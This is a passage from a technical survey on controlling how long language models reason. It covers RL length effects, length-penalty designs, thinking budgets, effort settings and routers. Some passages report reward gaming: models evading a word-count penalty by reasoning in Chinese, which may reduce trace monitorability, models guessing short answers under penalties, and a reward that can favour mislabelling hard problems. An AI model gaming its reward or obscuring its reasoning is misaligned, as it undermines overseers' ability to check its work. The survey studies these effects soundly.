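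Fatemi and colleagues worked out what happens when the training code averages this total over an output of T tokens. If λ is below 1, and leaving aside small errors in the second model's predictions, the average loss is

$$L_{\text{avg}} \propto -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

where R is the reward minus the last prediction. Training tries to lower the loss. If a wrong answer gives an R of −0.5, the loss is about 0.10 for a 100-token output and 0.01 for a 1,000-token one, so the longer failure counts as the smaller fault. For a correct answer the sign is reversed, and the shorter output has the lower loss.

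The T in this formula comes from averaging over the output's own length, the division that Liu and colleagues criticised. Without that division, the total would be about 20R for any output longer than about a hundred tokens. The result also compares finished outputs, but an update can only change the probabilities of tokens, so a lower loss for long failures does not by itself prove that outputs will grow.

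Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every output received a reward of −0.5. The outputs still became longer, and the loss fell as they lengthened. Since no answer was correct, the extra reasoning cannot have been reinforced for producing correct answers. This is the clearest demonstration that reinforcement learning can lengthen outputs for reasons unrelated to usefulness, though it involved one small model and four problems.

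GRPO had the opposite effect on problems of this kind. Every advantage was zero, so only the KL penalty remained, and the same model's outputs quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. So under GRPO, any effect of failure on length must come from problems that the model sometimes solves.

PPO does not lengthen outputs in every configuration. The effect depends partly on λ. If λ is 1, the formula no longer favours longer failures, but errors in the second model's predictions accumulate over the output, so Fatemi and colleagues recommend a value below 1. On a mathematics task in *DeepSeek-R1*, however, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95 and came close to it at 1. PPO also usually applies its KL penalty at every token, which *DeepSeek-R1* suggests may hold length down.

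Fatemi and colleagues think that negative rewards for wrong answers first make outputs longer, and that training then reinforces the longer outputs that happen to reach a correct answer. If so, training on problems that the model can often solve should shorten its outputs. They trained two R1-distilled models further on eight such problems, with no length penalty. Average output length across four tests fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens for the smaller model and from 5,249 to 3,149 for the larger.

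Average accuracy rose slightly, but both models lost roughly one to three points on each of the three mathematics tests. The smaller model gained 12.5 points on multiple-choice science questions. The researchers had also picked versions of the models that combined short outputs with reasonable accuracy. Even so, the experiment shows that rewarding correct answers can shorten reasoning as well as lengthen it.

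### Length inherited from a teacher

The small models in those experiments were verbose before Fatemi and colleagues trained them. DeepSeek had made them by fine-tuning Qwen models on R1's outputs, without applying reinforcement learning to them. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 3,518 tokens on the MATH500 problems it solved, while a Qwen mathematics assistant of the same size, not trained on R1's outputs, averaged 477 on those it solved. The distilled model solved more problems, so the averages cover somewhat different questions, but this can hardly explain a sevenfold gap.

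R1 learned part of its style by imitation. Its developers sampled correct traces from R1-Zero, had people and a language model rewrite them in a conversational style, and fine-tuned R1 on the results. They preferred traces that included reflection and verification. They added short worked examples of sums such as 1 + 1 to keep the model brief on trivial questions, but this did not fully stop it from overthinking.

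Further reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily remove redundant steps that a model learned from its teacher. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) located the first correct answer in the traces of three models. One was the same 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, and another, DeepScaleR, was a version of it with additional reinforcement learning. More than half of the correct traces from each model continued past the first correct answer, and DeepScaleR was not substantially better. Imitation alone is thus enough to produce long traces with redundant steps, but it doesn't explain why the teacher's traces were long.

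### Whether long traces are wrong because the questions are hard

Long traces are wrong more often than short ones. The distilled model's wrong answers on MATH500 averaged 11,519 tokens, more than three times the length of its correct ones. But hard questions need more reasoning and lead to more mistakes. If difficulty explains the whole pattern, the extra length may be useful, and shortening the traces would only make the model get more hard questions wrong.

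Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment on AIME 2025 problems that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly. In 72% of them, the longer answer was more likely to be wrong. In another experiment, the shortest answers from QwQ-32B were two points more accurate than randomly chosen ones and used 31% fewer tokens. These comparisons don't rule out the possibility that an early mistake makes a trace long. A model that has made a mistake may keep going because no answer fits, and stopping it sooner would not help.

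*Know When to Stop* sampled 32 answers to each of 30 AIME problems and sorted the 960 reasoning traces into five bands by length. In every band but the longest, wrong traces recomputed the same numbers 1.5 to 3 times as often as correct ones. In the shortest band, wrong traces did so 14.6 times per 100 words and correct traces 4.9 times. Expressions of doubt were about equally common in both. Total length can't explain the difference in recomputation, because it appears among traces of similar length. Difficulty still might, since the paper describes no control for problem difficulty within each band, and models could be repeating calculations because they are stuck.

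The same researchers then changed the training with a method called DASH, which divides a trace at each point where an answer appears. DASH gives a positive advantage to segments that reach the correct answer and a negative advantage to segments that leave it for a wrong one. Each further confirmation of a correct answer receives a smaller advantage. In the primes example, the first addition that reached 77 would receive full credit, and the needless repetitions would receive progressively less.

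Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 58.1% to 59.5%, although it lowered the AIME 2025 score from 50.3% to 47.5%. Outputs were almost exactly as long as before, but the model abandoned its current approach 41% less often. In this case, the gain came from using the tokens better, which suggests that length was not the main problem and partly supports the objection.

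On some tasks, difficulty probably better explains why long traces fail. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied puzzles in which a model must track an exact arrangement through a series of moves. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% on puzzles that needed 10 moves to 34% on those that needed 30. Fine-tuning on traces of the optimal length raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Long traces failed because the puzzles required many exact steps, each with a chance of error, so cutting unnecessary text made little difference. The paper limits this explanation to tasks that require exact tracking and excludes creative writing and dialogue.

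The strongest evidence that some length is unnecessary comes from a search experiment by Huang and colleagues, who work at ByteDance and Beihang University. Unlike ordinary sampling, which never reconsiders a token, their search kept four partial traces going and repeatedly retained those with the highest average log-probability over the whole trace so far. It finished when the marker that ends the reasoning appeared among the likely next tokens. They compared the two methods on 100 MATH500 problems, using a model distilled from R1:

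| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84% | 3,419 |
| Search, judged on the latest token only | 79% | 2,129 |
| Search, judged on the whole trace | 92% | 2,609 |

Every row used the same model and questions, so neither can explain why the traces in the last row were both shorter and more accurate. The search that scored only the latest token produced the shortest outputs and the lowest accuracy, so stopping early was not enough to improve accuracy. In traces chosen by the whole-trace search, the end marker tended to rank first among the candidate tokens as soon as it appeared. Huang and colleagues conclude that models have an implicit signal for when to stop, which ordinary sampling often misses.

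That conclusion combines two effects, because the search may have found better reasoning as well as a better stopping point. A cap of 10,000 tokens may also have put ordinary sampling at a disadvantage by cutting off its longest traces. Keeping four traces going takes more computation than writing one longer trace, so the search by itself does not reduce computation.

Huang and colleagues therefore used a step-by-step version of the search, called SAGE, during training. SAGE generated two of every eight outputs, and ordinary sampling generated the other six. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reports that a distilled model trained this way rose from 91.6% to 93% on MATH500, while its average output fell from 3,871 to 2,141 tokens. A larger Qwen3 model's outputs halved, from 18,342 to 9,183 tokens, with no loss of accuracy. After training,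 the models produced these shorter outputs with ordinary sampling. Part of the excess length had persisted because training can reinforce only sampled outputs, and short, correct ones seldom appeared.

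## Length penalties

SAGE shortened traces by adding short, correct outputs to the training samples. A length penalty instead lowers the reward for longer outputs, so a correct answer in 400 tokens gets a higher reward than the same answer in 1,000. Designs differ mainly in the standard used to judge length, which can be other outputs for the same prompt, a target stated in the prompt, the difficulty of the problem, or the point where the correct answer first appeared.

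### A tiny penalty at full strength

The simplest design subtracts a fixed amount, β, for every token:

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}_i] - \beta L_i$$

The first term is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and $L_i$ is the output's length in tokens. Suppose GRPO samples four outputs to an easy problem, of 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens, and all four are correct. If the reward depended only on correctness, every advantage would be zero. With β = 0.0002, the rewards become 0.92, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.80. GRPO magnifies these small differences when it divides by the group's standard deviation, which is only 0.045.

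| Tokens | Correctness only | β = 0.0002 | β = 0.00002 | β = 0.0002, without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | +1.34 | +1.34 | +0.06 |
| 600 | 0 | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.02 |
| 800 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −0.06 |

The size of the penalty has no effect because it cancels:

$$A_i = \frac{-\beta\,(L_i - \bar{L})}{\beta\,\sigma_L} = -\frac{L_i - \bar{L}}{\sigma_L}$$

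Here $\bar{L}$ and $\sigma_L$ are the average and standard deviation of the four lengths. In the earlier primes example, a correct output had an advantage of +1.29, so length now has as much effect as correctness did there. Training also makes two correct outputs less likely. *APR* (2026) derives the same cancellation and notes that DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, avoids it by discarding groups in which every output is correct.

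If the 1,000-token output is instead wrong and receives 0, the standard deviation rises to 0.38 and the three correct outputs get advantages of +0.68, +0.58 and +0.47. Correctness alone would have given each +0.58, so the same β now has little effect. Under GRPO, a small uniform penalty therefore affects problems that the model always solves much more strongly than those it sometimes fails.

A larger penalty can train the model away from correct outputs even in groups that also contain incorrect ones. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), three of six outputs are correct, and a length penalty reduces their rewards from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The advantage of the longest correct output falls from 1 to −0.17. *DRPO* weakens the training signal for long correct outputs but never lets it turn negative. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) instead proposes keeping the penalty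 small enough that a correct output of average length never has a negative advantage.

*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that the effect of a penalised reward depends on the training algorithm. Yu, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 with the same penalised reward under different algorithms. With GRPO, outputs shrank by 65% and average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 2.7 points. With RLOO, which compares each output with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation, outputs shrank by 53% and accuracy rose by 5.8 points. The result covers only one small model.

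### What counts as too long

Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, compared outputs with others in the same group. Each output gets a length score between the shortest and longest of the group:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{L_i - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

A correct output receives λ. A wrong output receives λ if λ is negative and zero otherwise. The training code multiplies this value by a weight and adds it to the correctness reward. The four outputs above would score +0.5, +0.17, −0.17 and −0.5. So would four outputs of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 tokens, because the formula ignores the absolute size of the differences. It also treats shorter outputs as better at every level of difficulty. Kimi's algorithm subtracts the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the weight keeps its effect. The penalty slowed learning early in training, so Kimi Team first trained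 without it and added it later.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the standard in the prompt, with an instruction such as "Think for 1,024 tokens." For a target of n tokens, the reward is

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n - L|$$

with α at 0.0003, so a correct output that misses its target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3. The deduction applies in both directions. A model that solves a problem in 200 tokens when the target is 1,000 has a reason to fill the other 800. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recommendation model, objects to exact targets for this reason, because a model can use up the budget with repetition.

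A second version treats the target as a maximum:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n - L) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

The clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003, a correct output earns 0.5 at the length limit, 1 when it is at least 1,667 tokens below the limit, and 0 when it is at least 1,667 tokens above it. On mathematics, the exact version scored about one percentage point below the same model trained without length targets, and the maximum version matched that model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver, a South Korean company, used both rewards in its own model. These designs assume that someone knows a suitable length before the model starts, and budgets set at the time of use have the same difficulty.

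Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, let the model's own success rate set the price of a token. Their Adaptive Length Penalty uses the solve rate p, the share of K sampled outputs that are correct. With constants absorbed into β, it is

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}_i] - \beta L_i \max(p,\, 1/K)$$

Each token in an output receives the full length penalty if the model always solves the problem, and a quarter of that penalty if the model solves it a quarter of the time. This assumes that a problem the model usually solves needs little reasoning.

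The main experiments set β to 0.0000001, so even a 4,000-token output lost at most 0.0004 in reward. If the code used GRPO's standard normalisation, the solve rate in the formula probably had little effect. It is the same for every output to a prompt, so normalisation cancels it along with β when all outputs are correct, and in groups with both correct and incorrect outputs the deduction is negligible. Most of the adaptation to difficulty would then come from the normalisation.

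The trained model adapted its output length to difficulty, using 5.35 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, up from 2.41 times. On MATH500, its outputs fell from 2,326 to 646 tokens while accuracy went from 81% to 80%. On two years of AIME problems, outputs fell from 3,906 to 2,254 tokens and accuracy rose from 22% to 24%. But the test stopped every output at 4,096 tokens, which must have cut off many of the original model's AIME attempts. The shorter traces are better under a tight cap, but these results don't establish how the models compare without one.

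Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAST*, convert the solve rate into a budget:

$$L_{\text{budget}} = p\,\bar{L}_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,L_{\max}$$

If the model solves a problem 75% of the time, its correct outputs average 800 tokens and the maximum is 4,096, the budget is 1,624. A problem that it never solves gets the full 4,096. The reward depends on the relative distance from the budget, $d = (L - L_{\text{budget}})/L_{\text{budget}}$:

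$$r = \begin{cases} \max(0.5 - 0.5d,\; 0.1) & \text{if correct} \\ \min(0.9d - 0.1,\; -0.1) & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

At half the budget, a correct output scores 0.75 and a wrong one −0.55. At the full budget, the scores are 0.5 and −0.1. A wrong output is therefore penalized less the longer it is, up to the budget, on the assumption that more reasoning might solve the problem.

Shen and colleagues used this reward to rank 20 sampled outputs per problem, rather than in online reinforcement learning. They then trained the model on pairs, preferring the shorter of two correct outputs and the longer of two wrong ones. The pairs of wrong outputs protected accuracy. With both kinds of pairs, a 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 outputs shrank by 18% and its accuracy went from 93.2% to 93.6%. Without the pairs of wrong outputs, its outputs shrank by 60% and accuracy fell to 90.0%.

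### Penalising only the waste

Two designs from 2026 try to identify the needless part of a trace. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) penalises the share of a correct output that follows the first correct answer:

$$r = r_{\text{correct}} - \frac{L - L_{\text{first}}}{L}$$

Here $L_{\text{first}}$ is the number of tokens up to that answer. Wrong outputs receive no penalty. If the reward for correctness is 1, the reward for a correct output equals Chen and colleagues' outcome efficiency. The output with 13 solutions to 2 + 3 would receive 0.04, hardly more than a wrong answer. A trace that starts with a wrong answer and corrects it at the end is not penalized, so the formula allows useful self-correction, but it does penalize a prudent check. It also rewards delaying the answer, since a 100-token check reduces the reward by 0.2 after 400 tokens of reasoning but by only 0.1 after 900.

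Yu and colleagues penalise reflection, which they measure by counting words such as "wait", "hmm" and "check". Their reward for each output is

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \big(1 - \alpha_1 f(R) - \alpha_2 f(L)\big)$$

where R is the number of reflection words and L the length. The function f rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its input moves from far below the average of the group's correct outputs to far above it. The weights α₁ and α₂ add up to 0.2, so a correct output always keeps more than 0.8. As the count of reflection words passes 40 and then 80, more of the weight moves from length to reflection. The design assumes that the listed words mark waste, but the list includes "but" and "however", which also occur in ordinary explanations.

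| Penalty and model | Tests | Change in length | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first answer, Qwen3-8B | seven, mixed | −23% | −0.9 |
| The same, with summaries removed | seven, mixed | −29% | −1.2 |
| After first answer, Qwen3-32B | seven, mixed | −41% | −2.7 |
| Reflection and length, R1-distilled 1.5B | five, mathematics | −53% | +5.8 |
| Reflection and length, R1-distilled 7B | five, mathematics | −35% | +2.7 |

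The penalty accounts for only part of the saving in the Qwen3-8B rows. Both versions began with fine-tuning on short traces. Reinforcement learning on the same problems, without that stage or a length penalty, already reduced the average from 8,298 to 7,633 tokens, with accuracy at 69.8%. Adding only the penalty cut that average by about 17%, to 6,303 tokens, and lowered accuracy by one point, to 68.8%.

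Yu and colleagues report no comparable run without a penalty, so some of their gain in accuracy may come from more training on mathematics. Their tests also capped outputs at 16,000 tokens, and the original small model averaged over 12,000 on AIME problems, so it probably hit the cap on some of them. In their comparisons, the reflection term seems to matter more for accuracy than the length term. Without the length term, accuracy still rose by 5.6 points and outputs shrank by 30%. Without the reflection term, and with a weakened length term, accuracy rose by only 1.4 points and outputs shrank by 58%.

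### Lost hard problems and short guesses

Average accuracy can hide large losses on hard problems. For Qwen3-8B, penalizing text after the first answer lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on average but by 4.6 points on AIME 2025, from 68.5% to 63.9%. In the same study, the Kimi formula shortened AIME 2025 outputs from 17,402 to 7,475 tokens and lowered accuracy to 50.2%, though accuracy on the easier MATH500 fell by only 1.4 points.

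Shen and colleagues also tested the Kimi formula by using it to choose their training pairs. Their 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 73.3% to 43.3%, a loss of nine of the 30 problems, and its outputs shrank by three quarters. The 7-billion-parameter model solved one more problem under the same formula, so the formula doesn't always lower scores. Neither study used Kimi's own training algorithm, so the results are better evidence about the formula than about Kimi k1.5.

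A length penalty relative to the group gives the shortest correct output the best score, even when the problem is hard. That output may have skipped a step and reached the right answer by luck. A model that learns to skip steps will still solve most easy problems, where an error is unlikely, but it will fail many problems that need long chains of exact reasoning.

A large enough length penalty favours guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a 20-token guess is right 60% of the time while a 3,000-token derivation is right 90% of the time. With a penalty of 0.0002 per token, the average reward is 0.596 for the guess and 0.30 for the derivation. The derivation has the higher average reward only if the penalty is below about 0.0001 per token.

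The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that GRPO with length penalties tends to collapse, often early in training, with accuracy dropping abruptly as outputs shorten. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) tested explicit length penalties and observed a similar collapse into truncated, wrong answers.

The normalisation is one possible explanation. If the penalty also applies to wrong outputs, four wrong outputs of 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens get the same advantages as four correct ones of the same lengths, from +1.34 to −1.34. Plain GRPO would ignore that group, but the penalty trains the model to produce shorter wrong outputs. A model that fails more often produces more such groups, so the process could reinforce itself. The survey describes a remedy called GRPO-λ, which adjusts the reward according to the share of correct outputs in each group. *Apriel-Reasoner*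 (2026) relaxes the penalty on correct outputs when the solve rate is low, and applies it only near the maximum length.

Models also guess outside mathematics. RecGPT proposes search queries for users, and its developers note that a short output may mean the user's intent was obvious or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input. A fixed length penalty briefly produced a model that used little compute and answered almost directly. As the penalty continued, the reasoning disappeared faster than the model could learn to keep its queries based on the user's data.

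### Can a reader still follow the trace?

Researchers have done little to measure whether length pressure makes traces less useful to a human reader. Most of the evidence concerns related properties. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three ways of adding length pressure on three reasoning models. It tests faithfulness through simulatability, which is roughly how well an observer can predict a model's answers from its traces, and monitorability, which is how well an outside monitor can judge from the trace what the model is doing. As the title indicates, length pressure did not always harm these properties.

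The paper also summarises two earlier studies of how length penalties affect monitorability, which had conflicting results. One, from 2025, found that penalising the number of words had no consistent effect, although the models learned to evade the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese is written without spaces, which may have kept the word count low. A monitor that reads Chinese could follow the trace just as well, but most of the model's users might not be able to. The other study, from 2026, predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks.

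Xiang and colleagues counted particular words and phrases in traces from before and after training with their length penalty, which shortened the traces to 49% of their original length on average. Repetitions fell roughly in proportion, to 47% of their earlier number, but phrases of verification fell to 34%, and signs of backtracking, such as "wait" and "actually", fell to 38%. The shortened traces therefore contained less checking even relative to their length. They are faster to read but show fewer of the places where the model was uncertain. Word counts can't establish whether the model was also uncertain less often.

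One version of the method in *Correct, Concise and Complete* removes the summary that the model writes between its reasoning and its answer. Fine-tuning on traces without summaries cut tokens by 10% with no loss of accuracy. The summaries may have been the easiest part to read, however, and the paper's ethics statement acknowledges that removing them might reduce legibility. The paper reports no test of this with readers.

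### Beyond mathematics and code

Researchers have tested several of these methods on other subjects, usually after training on mathematics alone:

| Test | Method and model | Tokens | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | After first answer, summaries removed, Qwen3-8B | 1,130 → 620 | 83.5 → 84.2 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | The same | 7,284 → 4,931 | 55.5 → 58.5 |
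| LongBench v2, long documents | The same | 2,980 → 2,559 | 39.7 → 37.6 |
| GPQA | DAST, R1-distilled 32B | 6,410 → 5,535 | 65.2 → 65.2 |
| MMLU, 57 school and professional subjects | Reflection and length, R1-distilled 7B | 1,257 → 742 | 63.4 → 64.1 |

Models trained to write shorter traces on mathematics also write shorter ones on other subjects, usually with little loss of accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, even the Kimi formula halved the length without lowering accuracy. The ability to hit a target length carries over less well. Aggarwal and Welleck's model missed its target by about 3% on mathematics, but by 20% to 40% on science, law-school admission and general-knowledge questions.

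All of these tests are multiple-choice and have an answer key. *Apriel-Reasoner* also trains on instructions with constraints and calls to software functions, but a program can check those too. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) lists the test sets of about 40 methods that use training to shorten reasoning or make it adaptive. Almost all of them test mathematics, code, science or factual knowledge. HGPO is a rare exception because its evaluation includes two tests of everyday chat requests, but it trains a model to decide whether to reason at all.

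Most of the formulas need an input that open-ended tasks don't provide. No program can calculate a solve rate for a short poem about a goldfish. If developers set the rate to zero because no poem is ever marked correct, DAST allows the maximum length. If they set it to one because almost any poem would do, the adaptive penalty is at its largest. A penalty on text after the first correct answer never applies. Developers could subtract a length term from a learned reward model's score, but they would then have to decide how many extra tokens to accept for a slightly better poem.

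Training on mathematics might also shorten the planning that a model does before writing a poem, which could make the poem better or worse. *Correct, Concise and Complete* acknowledges that it did not measure tasks that depend less on reasoning. The nearest result comes from *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026), which used Creative Writing v3, with a Claude model as the judge, to test a different way of making reasoning efficient. Writing quality stayed largely the same and in several cases improved. However, the method works on the model's internal representations instead of penalising length, and the test does not measure how much several stories from one prompt differ.

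## Thinking budgets, effort settings and learned switching

Length penalties apply during training, but users and developers can also control how much a finished model reasons about each request. A thinking budget limits the number of reasoning tokens. An effort setting changes how much the model tends to reason without fixing a count. A router picks a model or mode for each request. Some training recipes teach a model to judge when a problem needs long reasoning. Current products often combine several of these controls.

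### Budgets and effort settings

The simplest budget is a hard cap on output that the software running the model enforces. It usually covers both the reasoning trace and the final answer. Google's developer documentation page *Gemini thinking* says that such a cap does not change how the model allocates its reasoning. A model that hits the cap while still reasoning may return an empty answer, and the developer still pays for the tokens. OpenAI therefore advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start experimenting.

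A budget can also apply to the reasoning trace alone. Google's Gemini 2.5 models accept a thinking budget of up to 24,576 tokens for one model and 32,768 for another. Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes this as a soft limit, so the number of tokens used varies. From Gemini 3 onward, Google replaced the number with named levels, which *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes as relative guidelines with no guaranteed token count.

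Developers use similar names for effort levels but implement them differently. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) summarise the methods developers have disclosed in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in the system prompt. DeepSeek used different length penalties for the specialist models behind DeepSeek V4. Moonshot penalised Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget set for each problem. Thinking Machines Lab gave its Inkling model an effort value during reinforcement learning and penalised it for each token.

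A per-token penalty can produce an effort setting. In the earlier example, a 200-token check was worth adding only if the penalty was low enough. If training varies the penalty and the prompt states the corresponding effort level, the model can learn to write the check at some levels and skip it at others. After training, a user who selects "high" is in effect asking for the behaviour that was rewarded under a low penalty. This training rewards average performance at each level, so it does not guarantee that a higher level will solve every problem that a lower one solves.

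### Routers and learned switching

A router makes the choice before the main model starts. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT contained a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router chose based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continuously trained it on when users switched models themselves, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct. The first two signals are available even for tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a poem, but they measure what users like and not whether the extra reasoning helped.

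*AdaCtrl* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the switch into the model through two stages of training, starting from ordinary Qwen2.5 assistants with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

The first stage is fine-tuning on mathematics problems with difficulty ratings from 1 to 9. The assistant itself writes short solutions to problems rated 5 or below, and a strong reasoning model such as R1 writes long traces for harder ones. The researchers discard wrong solutions, put the tag "[Easy]" or "[Hard]" at the start of each remaining one, and fine-tune the assistant on the results. The assistant learns to begin every output with a tag and to write at the matching length.

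The ratings may not match what this particular model finds difficult, so the second stage uses GRPO to correct the tags. Each output's reward has three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{tag}} + \beta\, r_{\text{length}}$$

The first part is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. For the second, the training code counts how many of the group's outputs are correct. If the share exceeds a threshold, the problem counts as easy for this model, and otherwise as hard. A matching tag earns 1, a mismatched tag 0 and a missing tag −1. The length part applies only to outputs tagged "[Easy]":

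$$r_{\text{length}} = \frac{1 + \cos(\pi L_i / L_{\max})}{2}$$

Here $L_i$ is the output's length and $L_{\max}$ is the length of the longest output in the group. If the longest has 1,000 tokens, an easy-tagged output gets 0.85 at 250 tokens, 0.5 at 500, and 0 at 1,000. Outputs tagged "[Hard]" get 0 for this part at any length, so it creates no direct incentive to shorten them.

Suppose six of eight outputs to the primes question give 77 as the answer, the threshold is 60%, and both weights are 0.5 (these values are illustrative). The problem counts as easy. A correct 250-token output tagged "[Easy]" gets a reward of 1.93, a correct 1,000-token output tagged "[Hard]" gets 1, and a wrong 500-token output tagged "[Easy]" gets −0.25.

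Badly chosen weights can reward a model for mislabelling hard problems as easy. If only two of the eight outputs had been correct, the problem would count as hard, and a correct output tagged "[Hard]" would earn 1.5. A correct 250-token output tagged "[Easy]" would earn 1.43, but raising β to 0.6 would lift that to 1.51, more than the right tag earns. When every output is correct and tagged "[Easy]", GRPO's normalisation cancels β, as with other length penalties, so a small β does not always mean mild pressure.

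A user can override the model's judgement by supplying the tag. Asked for the base-2 logarithm of 64, the trained model wrote 1,144 tokens under a "[Hard]" tag. It wrote 252 and 386 tokens in two outputs tagged "[Easy]", where the user supplied one tag and the model chose the other. All three outputs gave the right answer, 6. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, AdaCtrl raised accuracy by up to 10.14% and cut length by up to 91.04% across four tests, though the two maximums may come from different tests.

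*AdapThink* (Xu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the amount of reflection without explicit tags. During training, it compares the length and reflection of the outputs in each group to decide whether to favour more or less reflection. This is meant to correct both overthinking on simple problems and underthinking on hard ones. On mathematics and code, outputs became 17% to 21% shorter and scores rose by more than six points. Both AdapThink and AdaCtrl learn difficulty from tasks that a program can check, and AdaCtrl's tag reward cannot be calculated without that check.

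### What the leading products offer

As of late 2026, the main control that the largest laboratories offer developers is a named effort level. Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The settings below come from Anthropic's and Google's developer documentation and from OpenAI's model pages.

| Model | Effort settings | Default | Can a developer turn reasoning off? |
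|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | Yes, at high effort or below |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | low, medium, high | medium | No such setting |

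OpenAI's strongest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also rejects requests to turn reasoning off. Some of the company's models have a separate "pro" mode, which does more work for each answer and can be used with any effort level.

Effort settings now include some learned switching. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that each level changes how often and how deeply Claude thinks. At "low" it skips thinking on simple tasks, at "high" it almost always thinks, and at "max" it always does. OpenAI and Google also say their models adjust to a request's difficulty within a level.

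ChatGPT has moved away from choosing between separate models. When OpenAI introduced a thinking slider in August 2026, the lowest position, Instant, still ran on an older model, according to iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT gets a GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning slider as Luna expands free chats*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that with GPT-6 selected, one model now powers every position from Instant to Extra High. Only the top position, Pro, uses another. ChatGPT can still start reasoning automatically while Instant is selected. In *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says it wants a higher setting to feel like extra time spent on the answer, not like a different model with its own tone.

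Anthropic advises developers using Fable 5.2 to control length and tone through the prompt, because the effort setting barely changes how long its replies are. It also reports that "high" already gives most of the gain in capability, and that "max" often adds only a little over "xhigh".

### What higher effort costs

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues tested how much these settings matter on individual tasks. They ran eight models: three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each model and test, they used the same tasks and prompts and changed only the effort level.

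Two of the four tests, AIME 2026 and GPQA, need a single response per attempt. AIME 2026 has 30 problems, with ten attempts at each, and GPQA has 198 questions, with four attempts at each. The other two, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, test agents, which are models that repeatedly run commands and read the results before the next step. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks. SWE-Bench Pro involves repairing real software, and the researchers used 44 of its tasks to limit costs.

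Higher effort raised average scores on the single-response tests, often by a lot. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75.7% on AIME at "low" and 96.7% at "xhigh". To separate the cost of effort from its benefits, Sun and colleagues then looked only at tasks that a model solved at every level. On these, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Other increases were much smaller. For GPT-5.6 Sol, going from "low" to "xhigh" multiplied the average cost per task by 2.5 on Terminal-Bench and by about 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro (from $0.27 to $1.24).

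They conclude that effort acts more like a multiplier on computation than like a ceiling. Suppose a problem needs 500 tokens. Raising a ceiling from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens wouldn't change how many the model uses, because it would stop at 500 either way. A setting that multiplies reasoning by four would raise the total to 2,000. A model can therefore use fewer tokens on easy tasks than on hard ones, as its developer promises, and still use several times more than necessary on both. But the multiplier varied between tests for the same model, and on one version of SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost less at "max" than at "high".

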